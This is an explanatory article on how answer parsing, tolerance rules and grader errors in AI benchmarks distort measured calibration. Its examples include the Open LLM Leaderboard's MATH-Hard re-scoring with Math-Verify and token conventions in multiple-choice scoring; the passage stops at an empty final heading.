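# How answer parsing and tolerance rules in AI benchmarks distort measured calibration

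## From a model's text to a calibration figure

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often it is right. In the usual example, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its share of right answers, and underconfident if it is lower. Calibration matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because users cannot check every answer and need some way to decide which ones to check.

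Researchers measure calibration on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored reference answers. Software called an evaluation harness sends the questions to a model, reads its responses and computes scores. For each question, the harness has to derive a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong from the model's free-text response. If it misreads the text or misjudges the answer, the mistake ends up in the calibration figure, where it looks like a property of the model.

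### One response, step by step

Suppose an arithmetic question has the reference answer 18. The harness puts the question into a prompt template, which may also ask for a particular answer format and a stated confidence. The stated confidence is the probability, written by the model next to its answer, that the answer is right. The model replies with some working and then "The answer is 18. Confidence: 80%."

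The next step is answer extraction, in which the harness picks the final answer out of the full response. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source harness, a chain of filters does this before scoring. The first example on its *Filters* documentation page searches for the words "The answer is" followed directly by digits, full stops or commas. On the reply above, that pattern captures "18.", including the full stop. A later example on the same page uses a pattern that must end in a digit, so it captures "18". If the number has a dollar sign in front of it, neither pattern matches. A response with no extracted answer is usually counted as incorrect, as it was in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), a study of reasoning models run on the same harness.

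In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one set of responses from the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school mathematics problems under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "final answer" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Verma measured only accuracy, but if the model had stated 90% confidence in every answer, it would appear almost perfectly calibrated under the first rule and overconfident by about 35 points under the third. Verma did not compare the rules with hand-checked answers, so the experiment does not show which of the three scores is closest to the true accuracy.

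The harness must also extract the model's confidence. A missing answer counts as an error, but a missing confidence tends to remove the item from the calibration sample. For example, the calibration code in *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether models stand by their assertions, drops answers that lack a valid confidence. If models omit the confidence mainly on questions they find hard, the remaining sample is easier than the benchmark. A parser that expects percentages may also misread "0.8" as a confidence below 1%.

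Then the harness compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. Exact match counts an answer as right only if its text equals the reference, usually after light clean-up. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, "Madison" and "madison" match once the harness ignores capitalization. Exact match is the default for generated answers in lm-evaluation-harness, according to its guide *Your First Task*.

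A harness can allow a tolerance for numbers, so that an answer counts as right if it is close enough to the reference. With a tolerance of 0.01, an answer of 3.14 matches a reference of 3.145. The lm-evaluation-harness guide *Custom Metrics & Filters* includes a rule of this kind, but its example extracts only the first unbroken run of digits, so "3.14" is compared as 3 and misses by 0.145. This is a teaching example, not a benchmark in use, but real benchmarks also extract the answer before applying the tolerance, so the tolerance only helps if extraction keeps the number intact.

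The third option is a model grader, a language model prompted to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard expert questions, uses one to accept equivalent formats of the same answer. A model grader can match "one half" to "0.5", but it can also accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one.

Finally, the harness turns each verdict into a 1 or a 0, and the mean of these scores is the measured accuracy. Calibration measures pair the same scores with the model's confidences.

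### The measures

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite set of answers can test this at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers marked right. Here are 100 invented answers in three groups:

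| Answers in group | Average confidence | Marked right | Share right | Gap (confidence minus share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | −10 points |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 80% | 0 points |
| 30 | 95% | 21 | 70% | +25 points |

Expected calibration error averages the gaps without their signs and weights each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\bigr|$$

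Here n is the number of answers, n_k the number in group k, and acc_k and conf_k that group's share right and average confidence. The table gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 25 = 9.5 points. The root-mean-square variant squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, which gives large gaps more weight:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\bigr)^2}$$

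This variant, which Humanity's Last Exam reports, comes to 14.4 points for the same answers. AssertBench's calibration function can return either measure or the largest single gap, which here is 25 points. The same set of answers can therefore have a reported "calibration error" of 9.5, 14.4 or 25.

Group size also affects the measured error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cuts the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, orders the predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each group. Wide groups hide errors because gaps of opposite sign cancel inside them, and *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that grouping can never raise the apparent calibration error above the true one. Pooling all 100 answers from the table reduces the error from 9.5 points to 5.5, the difference between an average confidence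 of 78.5% and an accuracy of 73%. In very small groups, chance can inflate the measured error. With 40 answers in a group, it typically shifts the share of correct answers by up to about 8 points.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence p_i and its verdict y_i, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

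Brier (1950) devised the Brier score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, aiming to give forecasters no reason to report anything except their real estimate. The original version sums over all possible outcomes, including both rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2; the yes/no version above is half that. If every answer in a group has the same confidence, the Brier score equals the squared root-mean-square error plus a term that depends only on the share of correct answers in each group. In the table, this gives 0.021 + 0.191 = 0.212. Most of the score is therefore unrelated to miscalibration, and a difference between two models' scores may not reflect a difference in calibration.

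Calibration error does not measure how accurate the answers are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

### How grading errors move the figure

All of these measures take the verdicts as given. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *m* the false-rejection rate (the share of right answers that the harness marks wrong) and *w* the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that it marks right). The right answers contribute *a*(1 − *m*) to the measured accuracy and the wrong ones contribute (1 − *a*)*w*:

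$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-m) + (1-a)w$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for model graders, but the algebra does not require the grader to be a model.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, and 70 of them are correct. The model is overconfident by 10 percentage points. The harness rejects 10 of the 70 correct answers and accepts 2 of the 30 wrong ones, so *m* is 1/7 and *w* is 1/15. The harness therefore counts 60 + 2 = 62 answers as correct, and measured overconfidence is 18 points, nearly double the true figure.

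If the model instead states 60% confidence on the same answers, with the same grader, it is underconfident, with a true gap of −10 points. The harness reports a gap of 60 − 62 = −2 points, so the model looks almost calibrated. A strict grader always pushes the measured gap towards overconfidence, but whether this makes the model's calibration look better or worse depends on its true gap.

False acceptances raise measured accuracy, while false rejections lower it, and which effect is larger depends on how hard the benchmark is. The two cancel when true accuracy equals *w*/(*w* + *m*), about 32% for this grader. The harness understates accuracy above that level and overstates it below, where there are so many wrong answers that even a small false-acceptance rate outweighs the rejections. If only 10% of the answers were right, for example, measured accuracy would be 14.6%, and the model's overconfidence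 would be understated by 4.6 points.

Lee and colleagues invert the formula to recover true accuracy as (measured accuracy − *w*)/(1 − *m* − *w*), estimating the two error rates from a hand-labelled sample. In one of their settings, with *w* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.1, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires around 200 labelled answers. This method corrects a single average. Correcting a grouped calibration error would require the error rates in each confidence group, because the effect of a grading mistake depends on the group it falls in. In the table above, rejecting two right answers in the 50% group lowers the expected calibration error from 9.5 to 7.5 points, while rejecting two in the 95% group raises it to 11.5.

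Random grading errors also distort measured calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that grading errors unrelated to a model's uncertainty do not systematically favour any uncertainty method when the test is only how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. But calibration compares confidence with the share of answers graded correct, and a harness that rejects a random tenth of right answers lowers that share in every confidence group that contains right answers.

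Real error rates can be far higher than those in the example. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 short factual answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the response, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. These counts imply that true accuracy was 82%, while measured accuracy would be 48% under exact match and 70% under the looser rule, so the choice of rule alone changes the overconfidence gap by 22 points. The false-acceptance rates are uncertain because they rest on 26 answers, but there is little doubt about the false-rejection rate of exact match.

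Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a smaller effect on 100 trivia questions. Exact match gave accuracies of 86% and 88% for two models. They then read every answer marked wrong, re-marked four as right for one model and three for the other, and dropped one disputed question, which raised the accuracies to 90.9% and 91.9%. One rejection came from a mismatch between "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In another case, the reference answer gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors. Because they checked only the answers marked wrong, any wrong answers marked right went uncorrected. Grading errors still matter here, and they matter more for better-calibrated models. Four wrong rejections in 99 answers shift the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 4 points, while the first model's whole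 calibration error after the audit was 2.9 points.

Such errors can also change decisions. Feng and colleagues used exact-match verdicts to choose among ways of adjusting a model's raw confidence, keeping whichever had the lowest Brier score. In one case the model gave a right answer with a confidence of 1.00, which the adjustment lowered to 0.72. This raised the true squared error from 0 to 0.08. But exact match marked the answer wrong, so the measured error fell from 1.00 to 0.52 and the adjustment appeared to help. Over the 141 answers, the adjustments chosen this way improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact match but worsened it by 0.103 under human labels. A system that used the adjusted confidence and withheld answers below 80% would have shown 57 fewer right answers per 100 while stopping only 8 more wrong ones. On fresh questions, the Brier score under human labels worsened by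 only 0.017, with an interval that included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What the confidence is a probability of

A confidence is the probability of some event, and the grading rule determines which event the benchmark tests. An answer is less likely to match the stored text exactly than to have the same meaning, so the correct confidence is lower under exact matching. Similarly, a wider tolerance raises the correct confidence.

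*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a function that sorts responses into classes, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" can count as one answer. A model may be calibrated under one sorting and miscalibrated under another. The paper derives confidence from many sampled responses to the same question rather than from a number the model writes down, but calibration depends on the matching rule in both cases. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, explicitly compares each stated confidence with whether a verifier accepted the proof.

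When a prompt asks only for the chance that an answer is correct, the model has no way to allow for the grader's mistakes. If the prompt explained exactly how the harness would mark the answer, the model could include the chance of a false rejection in its estimate. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence in its answers, the grader from the worked example will accept about 70% of them, and the harness will report 10 points of overconfidence.

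## Mathematics answers the Open LLM Leaderboard failed to read

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models with downloadable weights. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company that ran it, computed the scores with lm-evaluation-harness, so a fault in an extraction or matching rule could affect thousands of models at once. In February 2025 the company replaced the grading software for the leaderboard's mathematics test and re-scored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points and that some models gained far more.

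The leaderboard recorded accuracy and collected no confidences. What follows about calibration is therefore calculation, based on the accuracy figures.

### Two disputes in 2023

The leaderboard had an earlier scoring problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B scored well below the figure its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences among three implementations of the test. The original code compares the probabilities a model gives the four option letters. HELM, a harness from Stanford, checks which letter the model writes. At that time, lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness.

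The ranking also changed. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by about 4 points on the leaderboard's version but lost by 7 or 8 points on the other two. Some weak models did better on the leaderboard's version, so no single correction would have fixed all the scores. Hugging Face moved to an updated harness that matched the original code.

Later in 2023 the company added DROP, a test of reading and simple arithmetic, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP describes two faults. The harness converted numbers to a standard form, so a reference answer of 10 became "10.0", but it skipped any number followed by a line break. A response of 10 followed by a line break therefore failed to match. The harness also cut off a model's output at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12, so no model got credit for an answer with a decimal point.

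Hugging Face tried cutting the stored responses at the first line break instead, and the new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests. But re-scoring could not restore digits that were missing because generation had stopped too early. Hugging Face estimated that a proper fix would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and it removed DROP from the leaderboard.

### The MATH-Hard task

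MATH-Hard, the test re-scored in 2025, consists of the 1,324 problems at the highest difficulty level in the test portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They cover seven topics, including algebra, geometry and number theory. According to the company's account of the re-scoring, the prompt contained five worked examples, but Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* and *MATH*, the page for the task in EleutherAI's harness, both list four.

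The examples showed the model how to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness searched the response for this wording, extracted the answer and converted it to a symbolic expression with SymPy, an algebra library. It then compared the expression with the reference answer.

Forum users soon noticed strange scores. In *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, invalid-access (2024) pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large and capable model, had scored 2.72. In *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, diegottt contrasted the MATH score of 80 that Qwen2.5's developers had published with a leaderboard score of 0, though the two figures may not cover the same problems. When huu-ontocord, in *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0*, suspected a formatting fault, leaderboard staff reran the evaluation, got the same score and suggested that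 the test was simply hard for this model. They may have been right, but rerunning the evaluation under the same rule could not have shown whether the rule was at fault.

### Where the harness lost right answers

The examples that Hugging Face published include failures at all three steps:

| Step | Material to read or compare | Old harness | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | nothing | 5 |
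| Extraction | a sentence giving a perimeter of 14 + 7√2 inches | nothing | 7√2 + 14 |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | nothing | union of two intervals |
| Conversion | 100% | nothing | 1 |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |

The extraction failures came from models that did not write the required closing sentence. Many of them instead put the answer in a box using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for formulas. DeepSeek models typically did this, and the old harness could extract none of their boxed answers.

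The old harness could fail to convert an answer even when the model had followed the format perfectly. The equation in the table was in the required closing sentence, but the harness kept only the zero on its right-hand side. It also failed to convert matrices. In the comparison step, it could not handle rounding, match two equal matrices or treat {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} as the same set.

### How Math-Verify grades an answer

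Math-Verify, Hugging Face's replacement, has the same three steps and is more permissive at each. According to its official description, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the software extracts an answer by applying a series of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the software tries the last match first, and it keeps the first candidate that converts to a symbolic expression.

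The conversion step handles sets, intervals and matrices. It also repairs some malformed LaTeX, turns 10% into 0.1 and reduces "10 cm" to 10. Dropping the unit prevents many false rejections, but it would let "10 cm" match a reference answer of 10 where the intended unit was metres.

Math-Verify compares two expressions by checking whether their text or structure is the same, so it treats a + b and b + a as equal. For numerical expressions, it can also check whether they agree after rounding or whether their difference simplifies to zero. Users can set the rounding, and Hugging Face advises them to choose a precision that suits the reference answers. CAMEL-AI's `camel.verifiers.math` verifier, which is built on Math-Verify, rounds to six decimal places by default, so 1/3 matches 0.333333 but not 0.33.

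Math-Verify does not infer a suitable precision from the reference answer. In one test it rejected 100/3 against a reference of 33.3, which a user argued it should accept. In *Allow precission inference from gold*, the maintainer hynky1999 (2025) considered inferring precision from the decimal number but decided against it because this could produce many false acceptances. The maintainer's view was that benchmark designers should tell the model how many decimals to give. In the same test, Math-Verify wrongly accepted 1 for a reference of 2½, presumably because it read the mixed number as 2 times ½.

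The comparison is also deliberately asymmetric. The interval (1, 2) counts as right when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but the inequality counts as wrong when the reference is the interval. Many problems ask for the solution of an inequality, and a symmetric rule would let a model earn the point by copying the question. Similarly, a chain of equations ending in 101 matches a reference of 101, but 101 alone does not match a reference that contains the whole chain. Passing the two answers to the software in the wrong order can therefore change the verdict.

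### What changed in the scores

With Math-Verify, models received credit for 61 more problems on average. Scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top of the mathematics ranking, and Qwen derivatives filled nearly all the places just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged six tests, the top four models stayed the same, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

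The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93). A user's results table in *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores* lists 307 algebra and 193 prealgebra problems, so they account for about 39 of the 61 recovered answers but only 38% of the problems. Hugging Face attributes the larger gains to the many sets and matrices among the answers. Another possible reason is that the user's model, a small AceMath, scored highest in algebra (54%) and prealgebra (50%), against 10% to 30% elsewhere. If a harness rejects the same fraction of right answers in every topic, a model loses the most points in the topics where it has the most right answers.

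There is strong evidence that the old rule rejected many right answers. The published examples are clear, and scores rose most in model families known to use a different format. The accuracy of the new scores is less clear, because Hugging Face did not report a comparison with human verdicts. Hugging Face calls Math-Verify the most accurate grader because the software gives a score of 13.28% on MATH, compared with 8.02% from the older harness and 12.88% from a Qwen grader. But a grader that wrongly accepted answers would also produce a higher score.

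Some faults remained after the re-scoring. Hugging Face's *Releases* page for the library lists a fix on February 27, 2025, for some numbers written with a decimal comma, and later improvements in handling boxed answers with units or percentages. On March 14, 2025, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face staff member, announced that the leaderboard had been retired.

### What such shifts would do to calibration

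Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level when Math-Verify grades it, and the old rule differs only by rejecting some correct answers. The model's expected calibration error under the old rule then equals the accuracy it loses. For a model with the average loss, that error would be 4.66 points instead of zero.

The effect on the worst-hit families would be much larger. If Math-Verify's verdicts were all correct and the old rule accepted no wrong answers, the formula from the previous section would put the old rule's false-rejection rate above one half for Qwen models and near two thirds for DeepSeek models. At the DeepSeek rate, a calibrated model with a hypothetical true accuracy of 45% would score 15% and appear overconfident by 30 points. An equally well-calibrated model that used the required closing sentence would show almost no error, so a calibration ranking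 of the two would mostly reflect how they wrote their answers.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) provides figures for a single model and separates extraction from comparison. It graded the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, eight to each of 500 MATH problems, under three rules. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model usually put its answer in a box. The last column below is a calculation that assumes the model had stated 95% confidence in every answer:

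| Rule | Measured accuracy | Calculated gap (confidence minus accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only, text comparison | 18.55% | +76.45 points |
| Boxed answers also extracted, text comparison | 78.15% | +16.85 points |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | −1.35 points |

Nearly 60 points of the difference come from reading the boxed answers. Most of the other 18 come from recognizing equivalent expressions, such as 2√2 for √8. On problems from the 2024 AIME, whose answers are all whole numbers, switching from the second rule to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points. The comparison rule matters far more on benchmarks whose answers can take many forms.

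Assuming constant confidence is a simplification. If a model were more confident in algebra than in geometry, the algebra answers that the parser failed to read would fall mainly into the model's high-confidence groups, and its overconfidence would appear greatest in those groups.

### Following a format as part of the skill

Leaderboard staff knew about the format problem months before the re-scoring and at first defended the rule. In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* about a low mathematics score. Staff replied that a good model should be able to copy the format of the examples in its prompt, and that users need this when, for instance, they want data in a particular layout. They added that the rule exposed models that had overfitted to one format and might be useless for some tasks. In October, staff gave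 ChuckMcSneed much the same defence in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* but said they were considering a looser rule.

The argument has some force, because a correct number in the wrong place can be useless when one program passes a model's output to another. Hugging Face itself recommends stricter Math-Verify settings when developers use the verdicts as training rewards, so that models learn to write valid LaTeX. The research organization Epoch AI also enforces a format on the same 1,324 problems. According to its *MATH Level 5*, a response without an "ANSWER:" line gets no points. But its prompt states this requirement twice in plain words, so a model that omits the line has disobeyed an instruction. On the leaderboard, the model had to infer the required format from examples.

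However, this defence covers only the extraction step. It cannot justify rejecting an equation given in exactly the required sentence, or rejecting 0.333333 when the reference answer was 1/3. The leaderboard also already tested format-following separately, with the IFEval benchmark, so there was less reason to include that skill in the mathematics score.

Mixing the two can also make a change in style look like a change in ability. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* graded Qwen3-8B again after training intended to shorten its responses. Under the strictest rule, accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, largely because the trained model wrote its answers more plainly and used the "Answer:" line. Under Math-Verify, accuracy fell from 96.35% to 93.00%, in large part because Math-Verify failed to extract unboxed answers such as "Evelyn" or "north". A second pass that read the "Answer:"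 line recovered 3.23 points, so there is little sign that the model's mathematical ability changed.

One way to separate the skills is to report two scores. EleutherAI's harness does this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its strict score accepts only a number in the prescribed format, and its flexible score is more lenient about where the number appears. The code of XTuner, a library for training models, uses the same names for its two rules. The strict rule requires four hash signs before the number, and the flexible rule takes the last number in the response. According to a comment in similar code from Oumi, another training library, the strict rule also tests formatting. In Verma's experiment, described in the previous section, scores under a marker rule and a last-number rule differed by 2.5 points.

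Two scores can also cause confusion. In *GSM8K*, DavidGF got a much better result with the current harness and asked which of the two scores the leaderboard used. Staff explained that they had kept a year-old version, with different clean-up rules, to test all models under the same conditions. Using the same rules for every model makes a ranking fair only if the rules' mistakes affect all models about equally, which they did not on MATH-Hard.

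The last-number rule can also mark a right answer wrong when a calibration test has the model state its confidence. If a response ends "The answer is 18. Confidence: 80%", the harness takes 80 as the answer. Liquid AI's *MATH-500*, a 2026 grading design, reduces this risk by looking first for a boxed answer, then for an answer line, and taking the last number only if it finds neither.

A benchmark designer who wants to score format and mathematics together can still measure calibration by asking the model for the probability that its answer is both right and in the required format.

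## Reading the chosen letter in multiple-choice tests

There are two ways to find out which letter a model chose in a multiple-choice test, and they can give different confidences for the same question.

### Two readings of one question

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. In the first method, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the harness compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token, counting the most probable letter as the model's choice. The harness usually rescales the letter probabilities to add up to 1, and the highest one serves as the confidence. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 4%, 30%, 10% and 6%, and the other 50% goes to other tokens. The model's choice is B, and rescaling raises its confidence from 30% to 60%.

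In the second method, the model writes freely, often reasoning at length, and the harness extracts a letter from the text. The model can state its confidence, or researchers can ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. On the same question, the model might write "B, 90%" and reach B in seven of ten attempts. Neither these two confidences nor the earlier 60% is a reading error. The 60% describes the model before it has reasoned, the 90% is its own estimate, and the 70% measures how consistently its reasoning leads to B.

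The two methods also give different accuracies. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* tested five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on MMLU. The models scored 3.7 to 11.8 points higher when they reasoned first and the best extraction rule was used than when their answers were read from letter probabilities without reasoning. Much of that gain may come from the reasoning itself, so calibration measured from immediate letter probabilities may not apply to the reasoned answers that users see.

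### The space before the letter

Many models have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front. If the prompt ends with a space after "Answer:", the harness looks up the bare letter. If it ends with the colon, the harness looks up the letter with its space. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found both conventions in published research and compared them on 15 models with downloadable weights. They computed expected calibration error on MMLU in ten confidence groups. Five of the models show the range of results:

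| Model | Calibration error, bare letter | Calibration error, space and letter | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 | 56.25% | 57.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 | 57.43% | 57.77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.10 | 0.72 | 81.93% | 83.24% |

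All 15 models were more accurate with the space included, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the top two swapped ranks. The largest shift, more than 11%, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on another test, HellaSwag. Calibration error on MMLU fell for 12 models, significantly for ten of them, and rose slightly for the other three.

A parsing fault like the one that affected the Open LLM Leaderboard changes only whether an answer is marked correct, but the choice of token also changes the confidence. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose by 1.7 points and its calibration error fell by 5.7 points, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from the changed probabilities.

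A control supports the explanation. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues labelled the options with numbers, the two conventions gave Llama 3.1 8B identical results, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. When the same model reasoned before answering, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. Calibration error still differed (6.36 against 3.75), so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

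They recommend including the space, as a tokenizer normally would when encoding the finished line. The evidence is strong for open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They could not test closed models, whose developers do not release all the probabilities.

### Probabilities pushed to the extremes

Developers turn a base model, which just continues text, into an assistant by training it to follow instructions. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared letter probabilities across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice tests. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question.

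*Mind the Gap* also reports worse calibration after instruction tuning. With the space included, calibration error was 1.74 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 20.36 for the instruction-tuned version, and 0.50 and 3.77 for the same versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair comes from the same model release, whereas Müller and colleagues compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3.3 assistant. They describe their findings as observational and do not claim to know which part of training is responsible.

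Extreme probabilities can be well calibrated. If a model gives 98% confidence to every answer and gets 97% right on an easy test, its calibration error is 1 point. On a hard test where it gets half right, the error is 48 points. The confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers on either test, so Müller and colleagues plot the whole distribution of confidences alongside the calibration error.

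Reasoning models differed by developer. Letter probabilities collapsed to one option in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. One reason for such a collapse follows from basic probability. If *q* is the question and *r* a possible reasoning text, the model's overall probability of answering B is

$$P(B \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(B \mid q, r)$$

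A harness that reads the letter after the reasoning measures P(B | q, r), the probability of B given the question and one reasoning text. If that text ends with "so it must be B", the probability is close to 1 whether or not B is correct. Suppose seven of ten reasoning texts for the same question lead to B and three lead to C. Each reading shows almost 100% confidence in the letter its text reached, but the average over the ten texts gives B about 70%.

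Agreement across repeated answers estimates this average. Müller and colleagues compared it with three other ways of getting a confidence, using 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and only agreement was well calibrated. They suggest that the difference between using one reasoning path and using many may explain the result, but they did not test this. However, a model that repeats the same mistake gets a high confidence. The method also requires a second prompt to identify which option each response supports, which adds another extraction step.

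### Finding the letter in free text

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* applied several extraction rules to reasoning models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The measured accuracies of three Qwen3 models were:

| Way of finding the answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
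| Option letter in brackets | 47.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Answer field requested in the prompt | 52.6% | 59.5% | 45.8% |
| Many variants of "the answer is" | 68.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| Rule built into lm-evaluation-harness | 72.1% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Answer Regeneration | 77.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

The smallest model ranks first under the strictest rule, and the middle-sized model ranks first under the requested format. The paper did not measure calibration. If Qwen3-32B had stated 77% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy in the last row, but it would appear overconfident by about 62 points in the first row.

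Models often put the answer in a box or wrote out the text of the option instead of its letter. One rule took the last single capital letter and so returned the "C" from a unit in the option text. On questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, a rule may match a phrase like "B is correct" in the reasoning and wrongly return B.

Asking for a fixed format helps only if the model complies. The requested answer field did worse than the built-in rule for all three Qwen3 models in the table. But on the school mathematics test GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 93.5% with a requested format, its best score under any extraction rule. A harness can guarantee a readable answer by forcing the model to output a letter immediately, but then the model can't reason before it answers.

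Answer Regeneration, the paper's own method, gives the model its question and reasoning again, adds "Answer:" and compares the letter probabilities. The researchers hand-labelled 300 MMLU responses on which this method and the extraction rules disagreed, and the labels matched regeneration far more often. This is good evidence that regeneration identifies the model's conclusions better. But some of its gain may come from unfinished responses. The researchers stopped all responses at 4,096 tokens, which cut off 2.8% to 6.8% of those on MMLU, and for these the extra step can supply an answer that the model had not yet reached.

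Regeneration also works when a different model reads the reasoning. Given Qwen3-32B's reasoning, Gemma 3 1B scored 86.9% on MMLU, against 87.1% for Qwen3-32B itself. The letter probability at this step therefore seems to reflect mainly how clearly the reasoning points to an option, which makes it a poor measure of how confident the model that wrote the reasoning is in the answer.

Using a model as the grader can replace scattered errors with errors that mostly go in one direction. When humans checked 100 open-ended trivia answers per grader, they found that Qwen3-32B had rejected 43 of the 51 right answers, while R1-Llama-8B had accepted 64 of the 70 wrong ones. Qwen3-32B's errors would make the answering model look more overconfident, and R1-Llama-8B's would make it look less so.

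Parsers follow no standard set of rules. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a parser for MMLU-Pro that first looks for a letter at the start of one of the last five lines. It makes an exception for "A: Let's think step by step", which would otherwise count as a choice of A. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), a study of confidence training, scores science questions by taking the letter in the last box or, if there is none, the last standalone letter from A to D in the final 160 characters. A published score can be hard to reproduce even with the publisher's own rules. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* used the rules of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and got 63.0% for Qwen3-32B, against the firm's 79.8%, though differences in prompts or response length may explain part of the gap.

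### Random letters for unreadable answers

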